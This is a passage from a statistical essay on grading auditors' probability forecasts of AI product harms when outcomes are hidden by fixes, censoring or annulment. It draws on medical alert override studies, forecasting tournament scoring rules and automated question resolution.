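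The second condition fails easily. If the company had fixed all 60 flags that had no safeguard, their weight would have been 60/0, and the analyst could not have recovered their rate from the other 40. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often can't deal with selective labels even when there are no unrecorded reasons. They suggest using the experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes. As Chen and colleagues describe it, if several decision-makers consistently reject a case, the analyst assumes that it would have ended badly.

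This would be a poor way to grade an auditor, because the reviewers have read her flag. If she writes 60% and they all fix the problem because they trust her estimate, the method counts their trust as evidence that she was right.

Doubly robust estimation adds a second model to the weights. The grader first predicts a probability of harm $m_i$ for every flag, and then uses the known outcomes to correct the total:

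$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i+\frac{s_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-m_i)\right],$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if it isn't. Say the model predicts 10% with a safeguard and 40% without. Averaged over the band, that gives 28%. But the model expected 0.8 harms among the eight overrides with a safeguard and 0.8 among the two without, and each group had one. The corrections are 0.2 × 5 and 0.2 × 30, which add seven points and bring the estimate back to 35%. If the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the errors $y_i-m_i$ average out to zero, so the wrong weights do little damage. The estimate therefore survives a mistake in either model, given enough data. It doesn't survive unrecorded reasons, which are missing from both.

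### Ranges for the true rate

A grader can bound the true rate of harm in a band without assuming anything about the hidden flags. If a band has $n$ flags, with $h$ known harms and $m$ hidden outcomes, the true rate is lowest, at $h/n$, if every hidden flag was harmless, and highest, at $(h+m)/n$, if every hidden flag came true. The range is 2% to 92% for the 60% band and 2.7% to 76% for the 20% band. Even the 5% band, which has the largest share of known outcomes, could have a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%.

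All three of the auditor's probabilities fall inside these ranges. Each range is as wide as the share of hidden outcomes, so more flags of the same kind won't narrow it.

Following up old overrides narrows the ranges. If the company investigated the 200 forgotten overrides in the 5% band and found ten harms, that band's range would shrink to between 4.2% and 20.8%. The 60% band has no forgotten overrides to investigate.

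Such ranges are wide because they allow absurdities, such as 90 fixed flags that would all have come true when only two in ten of the known ones did. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a limit called the sensitivity level, written $\Gamma$, to rule out the extremes. It applies to odds, where a probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. Among flags that look the same on the record, the odds of harm in the hidden cases may be at most $\Gamma$ times the odds in the known cases, and at least $1/\Gamma$ times. If a share $p$ of the known cases came true, the hidden rate must then lie between

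$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

With $\Gamma=1$ the hidden cases are just like the known ones, which is what weighting assumes within each kind of flag. In the 60% band, 20% of the known flags came true, so the odds are 0.25. Setting $\Gamma=2$ allows hidden odds from 0.125 to 0.5, or hidden rates from 11% to 33%. Adding the two known harms gives 12% to 32% for the whole band. If each band is treated as one kind of flag, the results are:

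| Stated probability | Known cases that came true | Range with no assumption | Range with $\Gamma=2$ | $\Gamma$ needed for the auditor to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% to 52.5% | 3.8% to 7.3% | 1 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.7% to 76% | 6.5% to 16% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 20% | 2% to 92% | 12% to 32% | 7.25 |

The last column is probably the most useful because it shifts the question from the auditor's calibration to the company's judgment. For a true rate of 60%, 58 of the 90 fixed flags would have to come true, which gives odds of 58 to 32, or 7.25 times the observed odds. Someone who thinks the auditor is calibrated has to believe that the managers were this good at picking harmless flags to override. A company that praises its engineers' judgment therefore has little basis for dismissing the auditor because of the ten flags those engineers considered safe.

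Recording more reasons makes the required belief less extreme. If the grader separates flags with a safeguard from those without and applies the limit within each group, the $\Gamma$ needed in the 60% band falls from 7.25 to about 4. The safeguard explains part of the gap, which leaves less for unrecorded reasons to explain.

Mansouri stresses that $\Gamma$ has to come from outside the data, either from knowledge of the field or from extra outcomes. One rough check is to compare it with the effect of a recorded reason. In the 60% band, the odds of harm without a safeguard were seven times the odds with one, though that figure is unreliable because it rests on only ten outcomes. The table has the same weakness. It treats two harms in ten as the exact rate for the known cases, but a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 56%. A careful grader would also widen the ranges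 to account for sampling error. More flags would reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty that $\Gamma$ describes.

### Choosing which hidden outcomes to look up

Mansouri's *Hidden Tails* focuses mainly on a forecaster's worst errors. An auditor may have a decent average score even after assigning only a 5% probability to several flagged risks that occurred. The paper measures these errors with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

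Hidden outcomes can reverse which auditor scores better on this measure. In an example adapted from the paper, one auditor always says that harm is certain and another always says that it is impossible. Outcomes are known for a quarter of the flags, and half of those came true, so the two auditors do equally badly on the known outcomes. If all the hidden flags were harmless, the first auditor's average loss over the worst half of the flags is 1 and the second's is 0.25. If all the hidden flags came true, the two figures swap.

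For any $\Gamma$, Mansouri derives the exact range of tail losses compatible with the record. This is possible because the grader knows the auditor's stated probability and so can compute her loss under either outcome. A flag at 20% gives her a loss of 0.64 if harm follows and 0.04 if it doesn't. The grader finds the top of the range by giving the higher-loss outcome as much probability as $\Gamma$ allows, and the bottom by giving it as little as $\Gamma$ allows. The range is "sharp", meaning that every value in it could be true, so no other analysis of the same data under the same $\Gamma$ could narrow it.

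Recovering more outcomes does narrow it, and *Hidden Tails* includes a rule for choosing which to recover first. The rule ranks hidden cases from highest to lowest by the width of the allowed range for each case's probability, multiplied by the difference in loss between the two outcomes and divided by the cost of looking up the case.

The ledger has 270 overrides that nobody followed up, 70 at 20% and 200 at 5%. Suppose the grader wants to estimate the average Brier score more precisely and sets $\Gamma=2$. For a hidden flag at 20%, the allowed probability range is 12.9 percentage points wide and the two outcomes differ in loss by 0.60, so the expected loss can vary by 0.078. For a flag at 5%, the range is 7.0 points and the loss difference is 0.90, so the expected loss can vary by 0.063. The grader should start with the 70 flags at 20%, unless each takes at least a quarter more work to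 investigate. If only losses above 0.7 matter, the grader should start with the flags at 5%, because the loss on a flag at 20% can't exceed 0.64.

Under this rule, looking up the outcome of a flag at 50% has no value, because the flag's Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. But checking whether about half of the risks flagged at 50% occur requires those outcomes, so the rule shouldn't be the only guide to which outcomes to look up.

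Mansouri tested the rule on more than 50,000 LendingClub loans with known repayment outcomes. Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes, in a way that depended on whether the borrower had repaid, and repeated this 20 times. Using the rule to recover about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about the tail loss, measured at a fixed loss threshold, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%. A few loans evidently accounted for most of the ambiguity, so the rule would help less on a ledger where the ambiguity was spread more evenly.

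In the same experiment, Mansouri hid the outcomes with a true $\Gamma$ of 3 and compared pairs of forecasting models. A grader who ignored the problem by assuming $\Gamma=1$ would have declared a winner in all 120 comparisons and been wrong in 16. With $\Gamma=3$ and the worst 5% of losses, the ranges separated 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. Someone ranking auditors would do well to accept a similar share of ties.

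These gains apply only when there is an outcome to recover. A borrower who got a loan either repaid it or didn't, even if the analyst hasn't seen the file. A rejected applicant never had a loan to repay, and Mansouri says recovering existing records can't settle such cases. Likewise, the company can find out what happened after its 270 forgotten overrides, but not what would have happened if it hadn't fixed the 340 systems.

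### What hospitals found when they followed up overrides

When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may show an alert about an allergy, an interaction or an excessive dose, and the doctor can override it. Hospitals have been investigating these overrides for about two decades. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of them in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts, and reviewers later judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Two reviewers reading the same charts usually agreed. Only five of the studies checked whether patients came to harm.

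One of the five, *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018), followed dose warnings in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital for about eight months. Doctors overrode 93% of them. Two reviewers judged 1,418 overrides against criteria fixed in advance and found 88.8% appropriate. Two reviewers who didn't know those verdicts then decided whether the drug had harmed the patient. The study reports 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, which it describes as a fourfold increase in risk.

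The counts behind those rates are tiny:

| Override | Overrides | Patient got the drug | Adverse events | Per 100 drugs given | Per 100 overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 1,259 | 791 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Inappropriate | 159 | 20 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The 5.0 figure comes from a single event, which the reviewers classed as only possibly due to the drug. The published rates exclude orders that never reached the patient, and including them makes the inappropriate overrides look slightly safer. The study reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but Fisher's exact test, the study's stated method, gives about 0.24 on these counts. Inappropriate overrides may well be more dangerous, and Wong and colleagues cite earlier work that found up to a sixfold increase, but their own data provide little evidence either way.

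Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other doctors caught many of the 139 inappropriate orders that never reached a patient. So an override may not be the last decision. If a manager launches a feature against an auditor's advice and another team quietly filters its output a week later, a grader who enters "overridden, no harm" will blame the auditor for a false alarm, even though the other team in effect heeded the warning.

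Other studies also found few harms. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care and identified seven adverse events, which were more likely after mistaken overrides. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse events after 43 overrides of warnings against drug combinations that doctors should avoid, but a sample that small is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 7%.

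With thousands of overrides and few harms, the estimate depends on which charts reviewers read. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled eight overrides at random from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Of these 496 overrides, 68.2% were appropriate, but that rate may not hold for other prescribers. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* has a better design for estimating an overall rate because it drew 200 overrides from frequent overriders and 100 from the remaining prescribers. Researchers who set the sampling rates know the weights exactly, so they can use inverse probability weighting without assuming anything about why prescribers overrode alerts.

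A second review can also be part of routine work. In the hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those.

Almost all of this work looks only at overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is an exception, covering 182 alerts that doctors heeded and 200 that they overrode. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. They could include heeded alerts because a patient's chart shows whether an alert made sense for that patient, whatever the doctor did next.

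These alerts also came without probabilities, so chart review could not test their calibration. If the software had attached a 1% risk of harm to each dose warning, the ten events among 791 patients' orders would have been fairly good evidence that it was well calibrated, at least for the overrides that reviewers considered appropriate.

### Asking experts what would have happened

When a decision has prevented the outcome, a grader can ask experts to estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Doctors withdrew or limited life support for 867 of these patients, and organ failure or another arrest intervened for the other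 562.

In earlier research, three to five experts read a summary of each of these patients and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive. They chose from seven categories ranging from "no chance" to "more likely than not", and most of their answers were 1% or lower. Shen and colleagues converted the categories to numbers and averaged them. They then graded prediction models twice, once against real outcomes for the 1,068 patients who had them and once against the experts' estimates for the rest.

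Two of their models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well, but assigned very different probabilities:

| Model | Chance of ranking a recovering patient above a non-recovering one | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Trained to agree closely with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

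If the experts were right, the first model was off by 41 percentage points on average. It had been trained on a group in which 68% recovered, and the patients with hidden outcomes were generally much sicker. Anyone who graded it only on known outcomes would have missed this error. The second model matched the experts by making forecasts so pessimistic that it did worse on the patients with known outcomes than a constant forecast of 68%, which would have scored 0.22.

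Shen and colleagues caution that the experts' estimates are beliefs and may be wrong. Doctors withdraw treatment from patients whom they expect to die, so the profession rarely sees whether those patients could have recovered, and an expert trained on that experience may share any errors in those predictions. Shen and colleagues also doubt that weighting could replace the experts here, because which outcomes go missing depends partly on the doctors' prognoses, which may rest on bedside signs that nobody recorded.

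For the ledger, a panel of engineers could estimate what each of the 340 fixed systems would have done if the company had left it alone. Unlike a range based on $\Gamma$, this produces a single number for each flag. But scoring the auditor against these numbers measures her agreement with the panel, so the result belongs in a separate column from her score on real outcomes, as in the cardiac study. The panel should work from the original evidence without seeing her probability or knowing that the company chose to fix the system. Engineers who helped make that choice should not be on the panel, since they have already decided that the risk was real.

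## Flags still open at the deadline and questions that cannot be settled

Once a fix has prevented the outcome, a panel's estimate may be the best anyone can do. If a flag's deadline hasn't arrived, the grader can wait, but a recently started record consists mostly of such flags. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, analysed its predictions, only 743 of the 2,850 had come due and been scored.

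Scoring each flag as soon as its outcome is known gives misleading early results, because harm can settle a flag on any day, while "did not happen" has to wait for the deadline. Suppose an auditor correctly puts a 20% chance of harm within a year on each of 100 systems that launch on the same day. If the monthly risk stays constant, about 11 of the systems will have caused harm after six months. At that point, 100% of her resolved flags have come true, but if the grader counts the other 89 as harmless, the figure is 11%. Neither figure shows whether 20% was right for the full year.

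### Scoring a flag before its deadline

A flag still open at month six is *right-censored*, meaning the grader knows only that any harm will come after that point. The grader can still apply the log score to this partial outcome if the auditor's forecast covers every month, not just the last.

Her 20% leaves an 80% chance that the year passes without harm. If the hazard (the risk per month for a system that hasn't yet caused harm) is constant, each half of the year has the same chance of passing quietly, which is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89.4%. A system last observed at month six with no harm therefore costs her $-\ln 0.894=0.112$. (Where higher scores are better, this is $\ln 0.894$.) In general, let $F(t)$ be her probability of harm by month $t$ and $f(t)$ the corresponding density, which is roughly the probability she gives to harm in that particular month. The censored log score is

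$$-\ln f(t)\ \text{ if harm occurs at month } t,\qquad -\ln\bigl(1-F(c)\bigr)\ \text{ if none has occurred by the last observation, } c.$$

Here is how she compares with a more relaxed colleague, assuming a constant hazard for both:

| What the grader observes | Auditor who says 20% | Auditor who says 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No harm by month 6 | 0.112 | 0.026 |
| No harm by month 12 | 0.223 | 0.051 |
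| Harm at month 3 | 4.04 | 5.47 |

Each open flag provides some evidence, but only a little. The quiet half-year favours the colleague by only 0.086, while a single harm at month three favours the first auditor by 1.43. It would take about 17 quiet half-years to cancel out that one harm.

The constant hazard is a strong assumption. Suppose the auditor puts 20% on harm within a year but expects three quarters of that risk to fall in the first six months, because that is when customers try the assistant's odder features. She has then put 15% on harm by month six, and her penalty for six months without harm should be 0.163. The grader can't work this out from the one-year probability alone. Giving probabilities for three, six and twelve months would help a great deal and take auditors only another minute.

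### Systems that leave the record early

Sometimes observation stops permanently before the deadline. Suppose the company retires half of the surviving systems at month six because a supplier's contract has ended. Calculating the Brier score requires a yes or a no at month twelve, and the retired systems have neither. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until an event, usually handles this by weighting the remaining outcomes, much as the grader weighted the known outcomes in the ledger.

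Let $G(t)$ be the chance that the grader is still able to observe a system at month $t$. If $q_i$ is the stated probability of harm by the deadline $\tau$, the weighted Brier score is

$$\frac1n\left[\sum_{\text{harm at } t_i\le\tau}\frac{(1-q_i)^2}{G(t_i)}+\sum_{\text{no harm by }\tau}\frac{q_i^2}{G(\tau)}\right].$$

Systems that left early without causing harm get no term of their own, and similar systems that stayed stand in for them. For the 100 flags at 20%, the expected numbers are:

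| What happened | Systems | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in months 1 to 6 | 10.6 | 1 | 10.6 |
| Retired at month 6 without harm | 44.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm in months 7 to 12 | 4.7 | 2 | 9.4 |
| No harm by month 12 | 40 | 2 | 80 |

The weighted harm rate is 20%, which is correct. The grader would have gotten 28% by dropping the retired systems, or 15% by counting them as harmless.

Both the weighted Brier score and the censored log score assume that observation ends for reasons unrelated to the risk. An expiring contract fits that assumption, but companies also retire systems because they look dangerous. Suppose that 50 of the 100 systems have a 36% risk and the other 50 have a 4% risk. The auditor can't tell them apart, so she puts 20% on each, which is right on average. By month six, about ten of the dangerous systems and one of the safe ones have caused harm. Engineers notice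 near misses in the 40 remaining dangerous systems and retire them all. The 49 remaining safe systems stay in use, and one more causes harm. The same weighting now gives a rate of about 13%, so a calibrated auditor appears to have overestimated the risk because the company retired the systems most likely to cause harm.

Recording the near misses would not fix the estimate for the full year, because no dangerous system stayed in use to show how often the retired ones would have caused harm. The retirements did not affect the first six months, when about 11 systems caused harm and the auditor's forecast with a constant hazard implied 10.6. If a grader suspects that a company retires systems because of their risk, it is sensible to score every flag at the last date before the retirements began.

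### Cutting every flag off at the same date

Scoring at a common date has its own traps, which Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, worked through for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. They simulated forecasts of how long 10,000 products would last. One forecaster stated the correct distribution given what she knew. Another had the same information but expected failures too early. They compared the forecasters with several scores, all of which are better when lower:

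| Scoring method | Correct forecaster | Forecaster who expects failure too early |
|---|---|---|
| Only products that failed by month 4 | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| "Survival-CRPS", cut off at month 2 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, cut off at month 6 | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| Censored log score, cut off at month 6 | 0.546 | 0.711 |

The rule in the top row scores only the failures, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores of the forecast "the product will have failed by day $s$" over every $s$. The threshold-weighted version stops adding at the cut-off, whether or not the product has failed. Survival-CRPS is improper because it stops there only if the product is still working, and otherwise scores the whole forecast.

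If an auditor gives probabilities for three, six and twelve months, the average of her first two Brier scores is therefore a fair score at month six. It may not predict her full-year score, though. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late scored better than a less informed but unbiased one at a six-month cut-off (0.380 against 0.440) but worse at twelve months (0.943 against 0.920).

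Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring function can reliably reward an honest forecast of the average time until an event if observation stops at a fixed date. Two forecasts can agree about every day up to that date but imply different averages because they disagree about what comes later, and the observations can't show which is right. Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem. A grader with a year of data can therefore score "there is a 10% chance of a serious incident by month five" but not "we expect a serious incident after 14 months on average."

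Forecasts may also stop at the cut-off. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that predict when an Australian river will flood, neither of which forecasts more than seven days ahead. In over 81% of 665 forecast rounds, the river stayed below the minor flood level for all seven days. They could still tell the systems apart, with average scores of 3.29 and 3.74 hours. Likewise, an auditor's forecasts for the first year can be graded even if the auditor made none for the second. Their framework doesn't cover cases that drop out at different times, however, so a ledger with such retirements still needs the weights.

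### Daily scores and early resolution

So far we have assumed that each auditor makes one forecast and never revises it, but in practice auditors revise their forecasts as they learn more. Forecasting tournaments have long experience with such revisions, and some have handled them incorrectly.

The best-known tournament is the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. It posed hundreds of geopolitical questions over four years, and competitors updated their forecasts daily. Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe its scoring rule in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. The organisers computed a Brier score for each day until the event happened or the deadline passed, then averaged the daily scores within each question. They then averaged across the resolved questions, so a question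 that lasted a week counted as much as one that lasted months.

This looks harmless, but Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that it is improper. They consider a question with a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks, and otherwise resolving "no" after a year. A forecaster states $p$ for the first two weeks and zero after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. Her expected score is

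$$0.1(1-p)^2+0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p=74\%$. She believes 10% and does best by saying 74%.

The effect gets worse as the early window shrinks. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen give the best report as 99.86%. This seems to be a slip, since their own formula gives about 88%, which is still a serious distortion. AI flags are prone to this effect because they can resolve early only if the harm occurs. For the flags at 20%, assuming a constant hazard, the ACE rule would reward an auditor for stating 39% after one month, even though the auditor still believes the risk is 18.5%.

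Sempere and Lawsen found the same rule on Good Judgment Open and other sites that run on the same software. The company behind Good Judgment told them it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA during the tournament, but other participants had voted against correcting it. The Good Judgment Project won that tournament by margins reported as 35% to 72%. Sempere and Lawsen think it would also have won under a proper rule, since exploiting the flaw in their examples gave an advantage of about 10% to 20%.

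The repair is to fix each day's weight in advance. If a question could have run for 365 days and resolves on day 14, the remaining 351 days still count, with a score of zero. Metaculus already did this in 2021 and still does, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. The FAQ has to explain to disappointed users why being right about an early event earns them so few points. (Metaculus also refuses to backdate the closing of a question if the timing of the event affects the answer, because that would bring the flaw back.)

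A scoring rule that is proper on each question doesn't guarantee honest forecasts over a whole record. In the perfectly calibrated version of the ledger, the auditor has an average Brier score of 0.1005. Even if her probabilities are exactly right, a new flag at 20% has an expected score of 0.16 and one at 60% has an expected score of 0.24, so she can expect either to worsen her average. If the company judges her by that average, she has an incentive to report only the risks at 5% and leave out the serious ones. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for forecasters who choose their own questions, and suggest requiring an answer to every question. For auditors, this would mean agreeing on a list of risks beforehand and giving a probability for each.

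Summing scores instead of averaging them also removes the incentive to skip questions. Metaculus tournaments have done this since March 2024. They add up each forecaster's Peer scores, which measure how much better the forecaster's log scores were than those of the other participants. A skipped question scores zero. Prizes are proportional to the square of the total, which Metaculus calls "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. This is at least better than paying only the top few. In one simulation by Sempere and Lawsen, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three of a five-question tournament 13.5% of the time when she answered honestly and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her answers.

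Auditors should probably get two scores. The first would be like Metaculus's "spot score", which uses only the forecast standing at one specified moment. For a flag, the natural moment is when the company decides whether to launch, because the company acts on that forecast and later updates can't undo the launch. The second would be a time-averaged score, which would show whether the auditor keeps up with the news.

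### Ambiguous and annulled questions

Some questions can't be settled however long one waits, because nobody can agree on what happened or because the question turns out to make no sense. Metaculus has distinguished these two cases since April 2023. It resolves a question as *Ambiguous* when what happened is unclear, for example because reports conflict or the expected data never appeared. It *annuls* a question when the facts are clear but the question is unclear, because its criteria didn't cover what happened or one of its assumptions failed. It also annuls conditional questions whose condition isn't met. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions.

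This is fair to forecasters who read an unclear question in different ways, and it costs little if the discarded questions are a random sample. In an audit they may not be. Suppose an auditor has 100 flags at 20% and exactly 20 come true. The company's reviewers throw out eight flags, roughly the rate at which Metaculus has annulled questions. The apparent harm rate depends on which eight:

| Flags thrown out | Harms among the rest | Apparent rate |
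|---|---|---|
| Eight at random | about 18 of 92 | 20% |
| Eight harmless ones | 20 of 92 | 22% |
| Eight harms whose cause the company disputes | 12 of 92 | 13% |

Annulling a flag that came true distorts the measured rate far more than annulling one that didn't, and the distortion grows as harms get rarer. If five of 100 flags at 5% come true and the grader annuls three of them because the company disputes the cause, the apparent rate falls to about 2%. Such disputes are also likely to follow harms, since nobody argues about why nothing happened. A grader should therefore publish the number of annulled flags in each probability band and treat their outcomes as hidden, with the same ranges as for flags the company fixed.

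Some questions have this bias built in. Metaculus warns about questions that have no clear way to resolve "no" and so end as either "yes" or annulled. "The assistant has leaked customer data" is such a question if nobody is assigned to look for leaks. Only discovered leaks produce a score, which brings back the forecaster's dilemma. Naming a check that can end in "no", such as a search of 5,000 stored conversations by a given date, fixes this.

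*Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes annulment and arbitration as the two main ways platforms deal with ambiguity. Metaculus appoints "Resolution Councils" of one or more people for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. An arbiter keeps the question in the record, but if her decision is hard to predict, forecasters end up forecasting that decision instead of the event. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares the choice to one in accounting, where detailed rules are clear but encourage people to look for loopholes, while broad principles need someone to interpret them. For a flag about harm, I expect a mixture of rules and principles to work best in principle, but the report's grader needs at least the arbiter's name before the outcome is known.

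### Provisional scores from other people's forecasts

A grader who doesn't want to wait can score an open flag against the current forecast of a market or a crowd. The provisional Brier score is the auditor's expected score if the crowd's probability is correct, so an auditor gets the best provisional score by copying the crowd. Suppose the crowd says 5% and the auditor says 20%. The auditor's provisional score is 0.07, while a colleague who copies the crowd gets a better 0.0475. If 20% is right, the auditor has the better expected final score despite ranking lower provisionally.

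The method works better if the grader uses a later crowd forecast and the crowd learns what the auditor knows in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* makes this point about a bet on global temperatures a century ahead. A trader with the better climate model can sell at a profit after ten years, because each warm year moves the price. But this requires information to come out gradually and not all at once just before the deadline. Auditors often have confidential evidence that the public won't see until something goes wrong, if then. Against a public market, such an auditor would look worst when she is most useful. Provisional scores should at least stay in a separate column, and the grader should replace them when real outcomes arrive. (Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters against one another permanently, has to do without that correction.)

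ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasting, uses market prices in a better way. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark takes its questions partly from prediction markets and partly from databases, and adjusts scores for difficulty. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The price is therefore used only to adjust for difficulty, and forecasts are still scored against the real outcome. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100, expert human forecasters scored 75.6 on market questions. By the same formula, someone who only copied the prices would score about 72.3, which is a much more informative baseline than the 50 an uninformed guess would score.

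The benchmark is also an example of a record that is still mostly pending. The human experts' market score is based on 57 resolved questions and their database score on 521, yet the two scores count equally, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a database question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones from databases. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by human experts, but the objection is sound. An auditor's first-year score will likewise reflect the flags that resolve quickly, and may be a poor measure of her judgment on slow ones.

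### Software that writes and resolves questions

Writing clear criteria takes time, and checking outcomes takes longer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do both. Using news articles and company forecasts, the agents drafted 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents then checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve by searching the web. Keeping only the questions with the top rating on all three counts and removing duplicates left 1,499.

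In January 2026, three agents looked up the answer to each question, and a fourth broke the tie on the 131 questions where they disagreed. A human expert then carefully resolved a random 100 questions, three of which should have been annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% at Metaculus. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4% and these questions all had short deadlines, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 8.1% of them as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

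The agents made four errors on the 100 questions, for an estimated error rate of 4.9%. They wrongly answered "yes" once and "no" once, and they failed to annul two faulty questions. The missed annulments look like the more systematic problem. The agents annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, whereas a rate of 3.9% would mean about 58. Most of the faulty questions evidently received a "yes" or "no" anyway, and nothing in the record marks them.

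Even a few wrong answers matter when harms are rare. If a resolver gets 2% of outcomes wrong at random, a true harm rate of 5% appears as 6.8%, and a true rate of 1% appears as about 3%. The false harms come from the many cases in which nothing happened. A person can check every reported harm. Among 1,000 flags with a true rate of 1%, the resolver would report about 30 harms, and checking them would take six or seven hours at the study expert's average of 13 minutes per question. The grader would also want to check a random sample of the "did not happen" verdicts, since a missed harm loses more information than a false one.

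The agents struggled most with "no" verdicts. Bosse and colleagues note that many questions resolve "no" only if someone can establish that an event did not occur. A lack of news coverage is enough to establish this only for famous events, yet the agents wrongly took a lack of search results as proof that the American government hadn't added certain names to its sanctions list. They also had trouble with long PDF documents and databases that require filling in a form. Newer models may well do better, but no model can determine whether an injury occurred if nobody recorded it.

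An auditor can borrow the checks without automating anything. Before she issues a flag, she can give it to a colleague or an AI agent and ask whether two careful readers could disagree about the outcome, and whether someone with access only to the named sources could settle it. The pharmacy auditor's flag would fail both tests. It said that a child would overdose "because a parent followed its advice", and named no source that could show this. A version that passes might look like this:

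- **Happened:** During 2027, a hospital or poisons centre in the chain's area records an overdose in a child under 12, and the chain's stored conversations show that the assistant had recommended that dose to the family within the previous week.
- **Did not happen:** A named pharmacist requests the records by 31 March 2028, compares them with the conversations, and finds no match.
- **Fallback:** If the poisons centre won't share its records, the pharmacist uses those of the hospitals alone.
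- **Ambiguous:** The chain has deleted the conversations, or no hospital will cooperate.

This is clumsy, and it misses every child whose parents never called anyone, so it describes a rarer event than the original flag did. If the auditor thinks only half of such overdoses would reach the records, she should lower her probability from 20% to about 10% before the launch. Otherwise she will look like an alarmist for reasons unrelated to her judgment of the assistant.

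## Warnings that are acted on and so prevent what they predict

A warning can change the outcome that the grader meant to check it against. An auditor can look like an alarmist because people listened to her, as when the pharmacy chain brings in its pharmacists and the year passes without an overdose. A warning can also help cause the harm. Suppose an auditor reports publicly that a chatbot reveals customers' addresses when someone phrases a request in a certain way. Attackers may read this before the company fixes the leak, and then the flag comes true partly because she raised it.

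### Going-concern opinions

Financial auditors have faced both problems for decades. When they check a company's accounts, they must also judge whether there is substantial doubt that the company can keep operating for a reasonable period, usually about a year. If there is, they issue a going-concern opinion. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021), in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, reviewed 172 research papers on these opinions. Researchers call it a "type I error" when a company receives the opinion and survives, and a "type II error" when a company fails without having received one. Geiger and colleagues keep the terms but point out that neither is really an error, because professional standards have never required auditors to predict whether a client will survive.

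Such counts alone are a poor way to judge auditors. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 companies and issue the opinion to 100 of them, of which 15 fail within a year. Ten of the other 900 also fail. That makes 85 type I errors and ten type II errors. If "substantial doubt" means a risk of about 15%, the auditors did well despite the many type I errors, since 15% of the flagged companies failed and only 1.1% of the rest. If it means a 50% risk, either the auditors overstated the risk or about 35 companies survived because the opinion frightened their owners into putting in more money. If auditors stated a probability, readers would know what level of risk they meant, but still not how many companies the opinion saved.

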